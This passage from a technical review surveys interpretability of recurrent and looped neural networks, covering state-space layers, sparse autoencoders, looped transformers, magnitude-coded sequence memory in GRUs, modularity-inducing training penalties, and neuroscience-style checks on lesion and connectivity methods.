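where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, a(t) is the fraction of each entry that the layer keeps, and w(t) is what it writes. Both depend on the layer's current input but, unlike a GRU's gates, not on the state.

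Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, has a richer rule:

S(t) = α (I − β k kᵀ) S(t−1) + β k vᵀ

The state S is a matrix, k is a key under which the layer stores a value v, α is a forget gate, and β sets the strength of the write. k, v, α and β all change from token to token. The term in brackets erases what S already held under k. If α and β are 1 and k is (1, 0), the update clears the first row of S and leaves the second unchanged before the new value is added. If k is instead (0.6, 0.8), the update first turns a column containing (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). The rows therefore mix, but only along one direction per token.

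For a given text, both updates are linear in the state, so later steps multiply any disturbance to the state by matrices that the disturbance does not affect. These layers therefore lack the shared gain through which one stored item weakens another in a tanh network.

The dense mixing between layers comes from full weight matrices and nonlinear functions, which combine what a layer has read from its state. While the model processes a text, however, a lower layer affects the layers above it and receives nothing back, which is the one-way separability described earlier. Higher layers can affect lower ones only when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

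### Features and circuits in the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) asked whether interpretability methods built for transformers transfer to RNNs. Their work and several later studies of the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV analyse the vectors that a layer produces. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) analyses the matrix state that the model reads at later tokens.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to a feature. Young trained sparse autoencoders on Gated DeltaNet states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and gave every dictionary item the same rank-one form, k vᵀ, as the model's own writes, so that an item could replace a write. At a given token, Young removed the model's write, inserted the most active item at the strength the autoencoder assigned to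 it, and let the model continue.

The measure of faithfulness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero if they are identical. The table gives medians for one head in each of three layers:

| Layer | Write replaced by learned item | Write deleted | Write replaced by random item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
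| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The learned item did better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, but doing better than deletion is a weak test. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence after a replacement is more than 70 per cent of the median after a deletion, so a single item captures only part of what the model wrote.

Young can also predict the effect of adding an item to the state. The predicted change in a token's logit is the product of three quantities: the product of the forget gates since the write, the item's overlap with the query that later reads the state, and the item's overlap with the token's output vector. If the forget gate is 0.9 at each of ten steps, the first quantity is 0.35. The formula has no fitted parameters and no term for the layers above, yet its median R² was 0.98 across the eight items tested. This is a small example of deducing a causal effect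 instead of measuring it, which the linear state makes possible.

When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of the dictionary's items had a close match in another run, although the numbers of each type of item were similar. The items are hard to regard as the network's own parts if another run finds a different set that works about as well.

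Results also varied between models. In Mamba-2-370M, which has a diagonal state, replacement beat deletion at 88.1 per cent of positions, but the logit formula and attempts to steer generated text failed. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the replacement test gave chance-level results, which Young attributes to the autoencoder's training objective. WriteSAE is a single-author preprint, so these results need replication.

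*Towards Universality* (2024) describes a circuit in Mamba for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, the model should predict B. The study used path patching, a form of activation patching restricted to chosen routes through the model, and measured the effect on the final logits. The state in layer 17 was crucial. Corrupting the layer's input at either the first A or the B had a large effect, which indicates that its short convolution, a filter over a few neighbouring tokens, combines the two tokens before they enter the state.

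In this circuit, a local feed-forward operation forms the association, and the recurrence carries it forward until the model uses it. The two steps are easy to describe separately because the architecture already separates them. A dense RNN would have to use the same weights to form the association and store it.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

Looped transformers are closer to dense RNNs in one respect, since a nonlinear block feeds its whole output back into itself. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, distinguish two kinds:

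carry loop: h(r+1) = f(h(r))

re-read loop: h(r+1) = f(h(r), e)

Here r counts passes through the block f, h contains a vector for every token, and e is the embedded prompt. Ouro uses a carry loop, in which the prompt enters once and later passes receive it only through h. Huginn uses a re-read loop, in which h starts as random noise and the prompt enters again at every pass.

A looped transformer can use attention to access the vectors of all earlier tokens at every pass, whereas a classical RNN has only a single hidden state. Looped transformers also make few passes. In training, Ouro used four and Huginn averaged 32. Each pass mixes information densely, with attention combining information from different tokens and feed-forward layers combining the entries of each token's vector. One pass of Ouro-2.6B goes through 48 layers, so four passes amount to 192 layer applications.

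Like unit A in the three-unit ring, a component could do different jobs in different passes.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four models and found little sign that layers change roles between passes. Across eight passes, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other passes. They also measured how widely attention spread, how well a linear classifier could answer multiple-choice questions from each layer, and how well each layer's state predicted the answer directly. Ordinary transformers first mix information between tokens, then build useful representations, and then refine the prediction. The looped models tended to repeat such a sequence within every pass, although Huginn's mixing pattern didn't resemble that of any known feed-forward model.

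In Ouro, which has no separate output layers after the loop, the early layers of each later pass partly undo the previous pass's prediction. These results describe activity and involve no lesions, so they show that the stages recur but not that they are necessary at every pass.

Olszowiec and colleagues used eight statistics to describe where each attention head attends in eight models. They then divided how far a head moved between passes by how far apart different heads were. A ratio of 0 means that the head's role is fixed, and 1 means that it has no identity across passes. The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo, a re-read model, to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. About half of the movement was a drift common to all heads, and subtracting it reduced Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. For every model and dataset, a permutation test that shuffled head labels within each pass rejected the hypothesis that heads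 have no stable identity.

Attention heads can change roles between passes even when the weights are shared, as they did in a study of looped vision transformers cited by Olszowiec and colleagues. Their own test covers only the last layer of each looped block. It also measures only where a head attends. A head that attends to the same token at every pass could still copy different information each time, because the token's vector has changed.

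### What convergence explains

Part of this stability follows mathematically from convergence. If a pass leaves the state unchanged, every later pass repeats the same computation. Blayney and colleagues prove that when the state has almost stopped changing, the change in a layer's attention is at most proportional to the change in its input. Consistent with this, Olszowiec and colleagues found that the heads' movement correlated with the size of the state's update at 0.91 to 0.99.

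*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) shows that once a loop reaches a fixed point, any feature dictionary or circuit graph built from it will be the same on every later pass. This consistency gives no information about the earlier passes, where the model did its computation. The paper tests this on 64 looped transformers that all had perfect accuracy on inputs like those in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Similarity between passes, measured by Jacobians, hidden states or attention, was unrelated to which models generalised.

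Better evidence for stable roles comes from models that have not converged. In Ouro-1.4B, only 10 to 19 per cent of tokens converged by Olszowiec and colleagues' criterion, yet its heads kept their roles. But when Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro for many more passes than in training, its stages drifted from their trained pattern.

The difference between stable and drifting models resembles the earlier calculation with weak connections. In some re-read models, the update is A h(r) + B e plus a nonlinear part. Blayney and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude of 0.48 in a Llama model that its developers had converted to a loop. The linear part alone would shrink a disturbance to about 5 per cent of its size in four passes. In models this formula covers that do not re-read the prompt, A is the identity, which corresponds to a self-weight of exactly 1, so the linear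 part never shrinks a disturbance.

In small models trained to isolate this effect, a single number, ρ, replaced A. The stages stayed the same for up to 128 passes when ρ was 0.25, although training had used at most 16, but they drifted when ρ was 1. An explanation of one pass therefore extends to later passes in only some looped models, depending partly on the strength of the feedback.

### Interventions on particular passes

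Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, asked whether a concept keeps the same direction from one pass to the next. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes in one state affect a later state, averaged over many prompts. This average is a linear map from the earlier state to the later one, and the model's output layer translates the mapped state into words. They fitted these maps on 1,000 prompts, treating each repetition of a layer as a separate layer.

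One prompt was about the currency of the country shaped like a boot and did not name Italy. "Italy" could be read from Ouro's state in successive passes, and the lens could carry the concept forwards within a pass. But the concept disappeared when the lens carried the state from the second pass into the third. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which rewards a correct prediction at the end of every pass. Each pass converts its results into a form suited to the output layer, and the next pass encodes them again.

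In Huginn, by contrast, lenses fitted separately for different passes were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so a direction found at one pass could be used at the others. Some of this agreement might reflect convergence to a fixed point. However, Olszowiec and colleagues found that Huginn took eight to eleven of its 16 passes to settle on 90 per cent of its answer tokens, so at least the early passes were still changing its predictions.

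These differences affect how to run a lesion experiment. In Ouro, an edit has to be maintained through all the remaining passes, because the next pass tends to reconstruct the original content. In Huginn, edits work only within a window of about two passes, and editing in the last window works as well as editing in all of them. Wang and Reid found that Huginn keeps a concept available by recomputing it from the prompt at every pass, so it has no lasting store of the concept to erase.

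Olszowiec and colleagues got consistent results from a cruder intervention, adding random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. Noise four times as large as the state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text. Even noise 50 times as large had little effect on the re-read models, which is expected because their developers trained them to start from noise.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

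Most of these methods assume that features are directions in activation space. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a densely recurrent network in which that assumption fails (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, the network received each output as its next input.

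The small networks stored each symbol along a fixed direction, whatever its position in the sequence, and encoded the position by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They also built a toy version in which each symbol's magnitude is 0.4 times that of the one before.

Suppose there are only two symbols, A and B, and a state with two units. A adds to unit 1 and B adds to unit 2. The first item has size 1, the second 0.4 and the third 0.16. The sequence A, B, A then gives the state (1.16, 0.40). To read it back:

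1. Unit 1 is larger, so the network outputs A. Subtracting 1 from unit 1 leaves (0.16, 0.40).
2. Unit 2 is now larger, so the network outputs B. Subtracting 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0).
3. Unit 1 is larger again, and the last output is A.

All eight sequences have different states:

| Sequence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A A A | 1.56 | 0 |
| A A B | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| A B A | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| A B B | 1.00 | 0.56 |
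| B A A | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| B A B | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| B B A | 0.16 | 1.40 |
| B B B | 0 | 1.56 |

The two activities always add up to 1.56, so the eight states lie on a straight line. A linear readout can divide this line at only one point. That is enough to recover the first item, which is A in the top half of the table and B in the bottom half. But the second item runs A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B down the table, so no single point separates the As from the Bs.

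Lesioning a direction also fails to isolate an item. Changing the first item from A to B moves the state by (−1, 1), and changing the second moves it in the same direction, by (−0.4, 0.4). Removing that direction turns all eight states into (0.78, 0.78), which erases the whole sequence. However, adding (−0.4, 0.4) to the state for A A A gives exactly the state for A B A. One item can therefore be edited while the others stay intact, so the failed lesion does not show that the memory has no parts.

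Csordás and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on the trained GRUs. For the linear edit, they learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated direction to at most one position, and swapped a position's directions between two runs. They also tried this with directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. For the magnitude edit, they added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled to the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence:

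| Units | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A shortage of separate directions could partly explain why the 64-unit network uses a magnitude code. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but 64 units allow at most 64 directions at right angles to each other. With the magnitude code, the network has to distinguish only 30 directions. The behavior of the gates is consistent with this explanation. In a 1,024-unit network, different groups of units closed their gates sharply at different positions, which gave each item its own units. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new item entered at a smaller scale.

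The linear search can succeed even in a small network, so size alone does not explain its failure elsewhere. Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as input. These networks still solved the task, and swapping directions for pairs worked 95 per cent of the time. Without its own outputs, a network apparently cannot peel off the layers, so it learns a different code.

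As the last column of the table shows, magnitude edits also worked 94 per cent of the time in the largest networks, even though those networks demonstrably had a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate the order in which those networks close their gates. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the code the edit is based on. The case for the magnitude code in small GRUs also depends on the failure of the linear edits and on the probes. For the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences and a nonlinear one 4 per cent, while a probe that removed one item at a time recovered 97 per cent.

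These small GRUs do not store the items in memory in separate units or separate subspaces. They still have parts that researchers can change almost independently if the scale of each part is known. Separate subspaces are therefore sufficient but not necessary for this kind of editing.

Csordás and colleagues did not find the magnitude code to be the best description of their larger GRUs, and they did not test transformers or state-space models. They suspect that LSTMs could learn the code, and they argue that large language models might also be under pressure to compress, since they represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small state. However, the code suits a sequence that the network reads back in a fixed order, and it cannot provide access to arbitrary items. The sparse autoencoder and Jacobian lens results do not show whether large language models use the code, because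 both methods describe a feature by a fixed direction or a fixed rank-one matrix and would merge items that differ only in scale.

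## Networks trained or wired to have separate parts

The small GRUs just described learned different codes for the same task, depending on whether they received their own outputs. So when a dense network mixes its computations, the task may require this, or training may have done nothing to discourage it. To find out which, researchers train a second network on the same task with added pressure towards separate parts. If the second network performs equally well with separate parts, the task does not require mixing.

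### Charging for long connections

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu and colleagues applied to RNNs in 2023, gives every hidden unit a position and makes long connections more expensive than short ones. The network minimises

loss = prediction error + λ (Σ|w| + A Σ Dᵢⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|)

The first sum, over all the weights and biases, is the standard L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The second sum penalizes each recurrent weight in proportion to Dᵢⱼ, the distance between the two units it connects. λ and A set the strength of the penalties. Training can also swap the positions of two units to shorten the wiring, because gradual weight changes alone tend to leave long connections in place once a network performs well.

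The main network had 400 hidden units on a 20×20 grid and learned the 20 cognitive tasks of Yang and colleagues. After training, only about 100 units mattered for the tasks. Units with similar activity were much closer together than when Liu and colleagues shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. Networks trained with the L1 penalty alone, or with no penalty, were no more clustered than their shuffled versions.

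For a given number of active units or total wiring length, the clustered network made fewer errors than one trained with the L1 penalty alone. On a harder set of 84 tasks, the two training methods had about the same trade-off between error and sparsity.

The clustering test is weaker than it looks, because a unit's position has no effect on what the network computes. We could improve the clustering scores of a network trained without positions by placing units with similar activity side by side, without changing its outputs. The lengths of the connections are more informative. Most strong connections in the trained network were short, so neighbouring units with similar activity were also likely to be connected. However, a second group of fairly strong connections spanned a distance of about 0.6, and these probably link different clusters. With A = 1, the penalty on such a connection is 1.6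 times its weight, compared with 1.05 times for adjacent units, so it discourages long connections only mildly. Liu and colleagues did not lesion the clusters, so we don't know how independently the clusters work.

The same paper also reports that a network can solve the original 20 tasks even if its hidden units connect only to themselves, so these tasks don't require dense recurrence. Much of the lesion evidence discussed earlier comes from the same family of tasks, so the mixing in those networks may have been unnecessary too. The 84 tasks are a better test because they need feedback among several units within each module.

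### Charging for communication

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced spatially embedded RNNs in the same year. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, in *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), describes their system as a very simplified model of the brain under physical constraints. The added penalty is

λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ| Dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the communicability of two units, a sum over all the routes between them in which longer routes count less. A connection is therefore most expensive if it is long and joins units that can already exchange signals easily.

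According to the summary in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), these networks became sparse and modular but still performed their tasks well. They also became "small-world" networks, in which most connections are local but a signal can reach any unit in a few steps. Units with similar functions clustered in space, but the networks used a mixed-selective code, so modular wiring did not make each unit represent a single variable.

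*Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the strength of the penalty, λ, in networks that had to forage through changing seasons, a task that requires short-term and long-term memory. All the networks reached high accuracy, and their modularity increased with λ. The best balance was at a λ between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the network's size. Networks with 100 or more units responded differently to strong penalties than networks with 50.

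Sparsity can also help without any measure of distance between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each unit had few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple, hand-designed tasks. Sparser weights made the models less capable, though larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. These transformers are not recurrent, so their circuits did not have to stay separate while activity fed back through the same weights.

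### Making two groups independent

Instead of penalising connections, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, penalised shared information. They divided the hidden units into two equal groups in advance and minimised

loss = task error + λ₁ × (sum of squared weights)/2 + λ₂ × Î

Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the other's. The estimate comes from a second network that compares real pairs of group states, recorded at the same moment, with randomly shuffled pairs. The more easily this network can distinguish the real pairs from the shuffled ones, the more information the groups share. Training alternates between 20 updates of this network and one update of the RNN's weights to lower the estimate.

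In the first task, a network of 40 tanh units had to remember two bits, each of which separate input pulses switched on or off. The table gives averages over 20 runs, and the separation score measures how far each group's activity follows only one of the two outputs:

| Measure | With the information penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Separation score (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.07 |
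| Q of the activity correlations | 0.30 | −0.02 |

Most units responded to both bits without the penalty. Adding it tended to make each group specialise in one bit, and every run still succeeded. The task therefore did not require most units to respond to both bits, even in a network of tanh units. The penalty may have slightly reduced accuracy without affecting the success rate, since a run counted as successful if its outputs were correct more than 90 per cent of the time.

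The penalty favours independent groups, but groups can be independent without dividing the task between them. Two groups share no information if each stores one of two independent bits, but they also share none if one stores both bits and the other produces only noise. Something like the second case happened in many runs. The Q of the recurrent weights stayed below 0.1 in ten of the 20 runs, and in a representative case one group performed nearly all of the task while the other had lost most of its connections.

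In the second task, a GRU with 100 units had to separate two chaotic signals from their sum. Its outputs accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the original signals. The activity was clearly modular, with a Q of 0.38, but the Q of the recurrent weights was only 0.09. When Tomoda and colleagues removed the penalty on squared weights, the activity remained just as modular and the Q of the weights fell to 0.01. The two groups could therefore behave quite independently even though their wiring was hardly clustered.

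In both tasks, the activity became modular earlier in training than the weights did. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* found that spatially embedded networks first took on the brain's geometry, then partly lost it as they learned their task. The order probably depends on whether the pressure acts on the activity or on the connections, so neither result shows that one kind of modularity generally causes the other.

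### Whether clustered wiring produces specialised parts

Béna and Goodman fixed the wiring in advance and measured what the parts learned to do. Their networks had two densely recurrent modules, with 25 units each in the main experiment. Each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit for "odd" or "even".

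They varied the fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. To measure specialisation, they tested how well a separate network could read each digit from each module, how much performance dropped when they removed a module, and how each module's activity changed when one digit stayed fixed and the other varied. All three measures gave similar results. The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

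The formula for Q gives 0.4 for about 69 connections in each direction and 0.498 for one. Most of the change in specialisation therefore happened while Q rose by less than 0.1, so Q is a poor guide to whether two densely recurrent modules do different jobs. The network was also less accurate when its modules had fewer connections between them, though this may be partly because it had fewer weights to train.

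Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. When Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, the modules specialised more. These results fit the earlier theory that the range of combinations in the data affects whether separate codes are efficient, though the experiment varied how often the digits matched rather than removing particular combinations.

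Scarce resources also encouraged specialisation. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if they were too small for one module to recognise both digits alone. A layer of only five units between the modules and the output had a similar effect. Scarcity can stop two modules from duplicating each other's work while still crowding the units inside each one, so this result is compatible with the suggestion that crowding made ARC's 16-unit network hard to explain.

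Specialisation also changed during a trial. With constant inputs and many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the inputs were noisy, it kept falling because each step brought new information worth sharing between the modules. If only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in it. We might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network depending on which time step we examined.

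### Functions that need feedback loops

These experiments show that mixing is often optional, but some tasks may require feedback between units. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) tested this in very small networks. They trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four units, excluding self-connections, on all 65,536 functions that turn four binary inputs into one binary output. They trained each wiring on each function from ten random starting points and counted the function as solved if any of the ten attempts got every input right.

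For many functions, the smallest wirings that worked contained loops of two or three units. Deleting any connection from such a wiring prevents the network from learning the function. The units in a loop all depend on each other, so the loop can't be split into parts where influence runs in only one direction.

This applies to networks with a fixed number of units that run for three steps. A larger network might compute the same function without a loop. The ban on self-connections also matters, because without them a unit's signal can return to it only through another unit. The results therefore show that a task can require feedback in a network of a given size and design, but not that it requires feedback in every network.

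### Cutting up a trained network

In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022), Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues tried to divide networks that had been trained in the ordinary way, so that they could reuse or replace parts of a model without retraining it. Their 60 models included simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, and performed five kinds of language task.

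Here, a "module" is a reduced copy of the network that recognises one output label. For a network that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the verb module is made as follows:

1. Run the network on examples with the label "verb" and on examples with other labels.
2. For each hidden unit, compare its average absolute activity in the two sets.
3. Remove the units that are more active for the other labels, starting with the largest differences and stopping once about 20 per cent are gone.
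4. Merge the remaining outputs into two, "verb" and "not verb".

To reproduce the original network, one runs all the modules on the same input and combines their answers. Imtiaz and colleagues either removed the same units at every time step or chose them separately for each step:

| Type of model | Average change in accuracy, same units removed throughout | Average change, units chosen for each step |
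|---|---|---|
| One output | −0.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Many outputs | −50.9 points | −1.0 points |

The difference in the second row is consistent with units having different roles at different steps. But choosing units separately for each step also lets a module encode which labels are common at that position. Imtiaz and colleagues attribute the other method's failure to the loss of this kind of information.

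The modules were practical to reuse. When Imtiaz and colleagues combined two modules from the same classification model, accuracy averaged only 0.6 points lower than in a network trained from scratch on those two labels. Replacing a module with one from a different type of model lowered accuracy more, by about 8.5 points on average.

None of this shows that the original networks had separate parts. The modules kept most of the original parameters, with an average overlap of about 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical. If two modules each lack at most 20 per cent of the units, they share at least 60 per cent. A set of 12 modules for 12 word types contains about ten times as many parameters as the original network, not counting separate copies for each time step. Removing the same number of units at random would help test whether the chosen units are less relevant to the label or the network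 has units to spare.

"Decomposing" the network therefore divides its outputs among the modules but copies most of its computation into them. Replacing a module changes how the combined system handles one label, but each module may be as hard to understand as the original network.

### Explaining one network with another

A complete explanation of a modular network does not explain a dense one, even if the two networks match on every test. For example, if a network keeps the two bits of the memory task in different groups of units, silencing one group should mainly damage one bit. That prediction would probably be wrong for a network in which most units respond to both bits.

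A modular network and a dense one may also make different mistakes, as ARC's handmade and trained networks did. A modular network that answers correctly may not help us explain why a dense network gave a particular wrong answer.

A modular network can still give us hypotheses about a dense one. If it has a separate part for each of two memories, we can look for two matching subspaces in the dense network and lesion each of them. The explanation then depends on whether the dense network passes that test.

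Another option is to use the modular network instead of the dense one. Its explanation then applies directly to the network in use, but that network may perform worse. In several of these experiments, modular RNNs lost little or no detectable performance, but the networks whose sizes are given above had at most a few hundred units and performed simple tasks.

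## Checks on the methods themselves

A flexible method of searching a dense network for two separate subspaces may find them where none exist, and a crude method may miss ones that do. One way to check for both errors is to try the method on a system whose workings we already know.

### A processor with known modules

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers designed it with separate modules, including registers that store numbers, a decoder that interprets instructions and a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, so they could record from or damage any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

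Like an RNN, the processor has feedback, because its next state depends on its current state and on the instruction it reads. Its wiring is sparse because each transistor has only three terminals, so its modules should be easier to find than those of a dense network.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each of three games. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 transistors stopped two games when lesioned and 186 stopped only one. Lesioning any of the rest made no difference. If lesioning one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and lesioning another stops only Space Invaders, the pair meets the definition of a double dissociation. Yet no transistor is specialised for a game, because the transistors belong to simple components such as adders, and the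 games differ in which components they need.

The other methods also gave a mixture of true and misleading results:

| Method | Result | What the chip really does |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | All transistors are physically of one type |
| Relate activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
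| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | Correct |
| The same test, during Pitfall | The accumulator does not affect the registers | It does |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

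The chip has modules, but these methods largely failed to find them. So if lesions or clustering fail to divide a dense RNN, we can't conclude that it has no parts. Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of behaviours, because each game uses many functions at once. A lesion would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. Comparisons between whole tasks in multi-task RNNs have the same weakness.

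Their outcome measure was also crude, since a lesion counted only if it stopped the first frame from appearing. They tested methods that were already standard, not newer ones such as patching within a time window. They add that better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

### The fly's compass

Neuroscientists did have such a theory for the neurons that track which way a fly is facing. In the 1990s, theorists studying the sense of direction in rats proposed a ring of neurons, each representing one direction. Nearby neurons excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so the activity settles into a single bump that can stay in place without input. Two other sets of neurons receive the bump and send it back to the ring slightly shifted, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the animal turns,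 one set becomes more active and moves the bump in its own direction.

In 2015, researchers recorded a bump of this kind in fruit flies. It moved around a ring-shaped brain structure as the fly turned, even in darkness. Other researchers later made the bump jump by stimulating a different part of the ring. An electron microscopy map of the wiring included two sets of neurons with displaced connections and other neurons that spread inhibition widely, much as the theory required.

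The compass is therefore a recurrent circuit whose wiring supports an explanation that theorists had reached by other means. The neurons that shift the bump have a distinct role, but the memory is held by the whole loop, and no smaller part could hold it alone.

The fly example is less informative about dense networks because a fly's neurons come in distinct types with orderly connections, so most of the possible connections are absent. A trained RNN may store a direction on a ring-shaped attractor even though its wiring doesn't look like a ring.

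### Connections inferred from activity

Microscopy of this kind is slow and expensive, so neuroscientists often try to infer connections from recorded activity instead. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that when recurrence is strong, even sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but unconnected. The bias remains even with large amounts of data from every neuron in the circuit.

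A small example shows how this can happen. Unit C connects to unit A, but unit B doesn't. C is at 0, 1 or 2 equally often. A cannot rise above 1, so one step later it is at 0 if C was at 0, and at 1 otherwise. B follows the same signal as C and cannot rise above 1 either. B is at 0 when C is at 0 and at 1 otherwise 90% of the time, and has the opposite value the other 10%.

If an analyst assumes that A responds linearly and fits the weights of B and C by least squares, the estimates with unlimited data are 0.35 for B and 0.36 for C. The analyst would conclude that both units drive A about equally, although B has no connection to A.

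The linear model gives B a false connection to A because a straight line cannot describe how A levels off, and B's activity has the right shape to correct the error. A model that let A level off would give B a weight of zero, since C would then account for everything A does. Even the linear model would give B a weight of zero if B were unrelated to C. The false connection therefore requires both a wrong model and a strong correlation between B and C. Strong recurrence produces this correlation, and Das and Fiete argue that some mismatch between the model and the real network is inevitable.

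The researchers suggest recording while strong noise or a large disturbance keeps the network far from its usual activity. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) mentions a simple suppressive input as one way to do this. In the example, an input that stopped C from rising above 1 would keep A in its linear range, and the same linear fit would give B a weight of zero. The researchers say in Medical Xpress (2020) that, with enough data of this kind, even a simple method based on correlations could do much better than sophisticated methods do on ordinary data.

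We can read an artificial RNN's weights directly instead of inferring them, but the same error can occur when we explain a trained RNN by fitting a simpler model to its activity. Two separate parts that follow related signals may then look connected and make the network seem less modular than it is.

### Training the same network again

Many of the explanations discussed so far come from one network or a few. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 simple RNNs with 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after an equal interval. Although the task and training method were the same, one trained network reused its timing mechanism, following the same path through activity space during both intervals, while another used a different region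 for each.

To compare all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues reduced the dynamics of each to a small graph, in which the nodes are regions of activity space and the arrows show how the network moves between them. Four graphs covered 93 per cent of the networks. The most common type among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 simple RNNs. Activity on the training inputs only partly predicted a network's type (Cohen's kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some differences appeared only at intervals longer than those in training.

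Networks trained on a context-dependent task varied much less, differing in degree rather than in kind. Turner and colleagues suspect that a task leaves networks less freedom when it requires an informative output at every step instead of only at the end.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this variety on a larger scale. Solution degeneracy means that networks perform a task equally well but differ internally. They trained 3,400 RNNs with tanh units and unrestricted recurrent matrices on four tasks: flip-flop memory, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves and path integration. For each setting they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, and they compared them at three levels:

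- **Behaviour:** They doubled the length of the trial or the delay, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.
- **Dynamics:** For each network they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state from recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after the best rotation.
- **Weights:** They measured the distance between two recurrent matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

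To find out how much of the difference in dynamics was noise, researchers split the activity of a single network into two halves and compared them. The distances between halves were on average about a tenth of the distances between networks, so the networks really did differ.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
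| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparse or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

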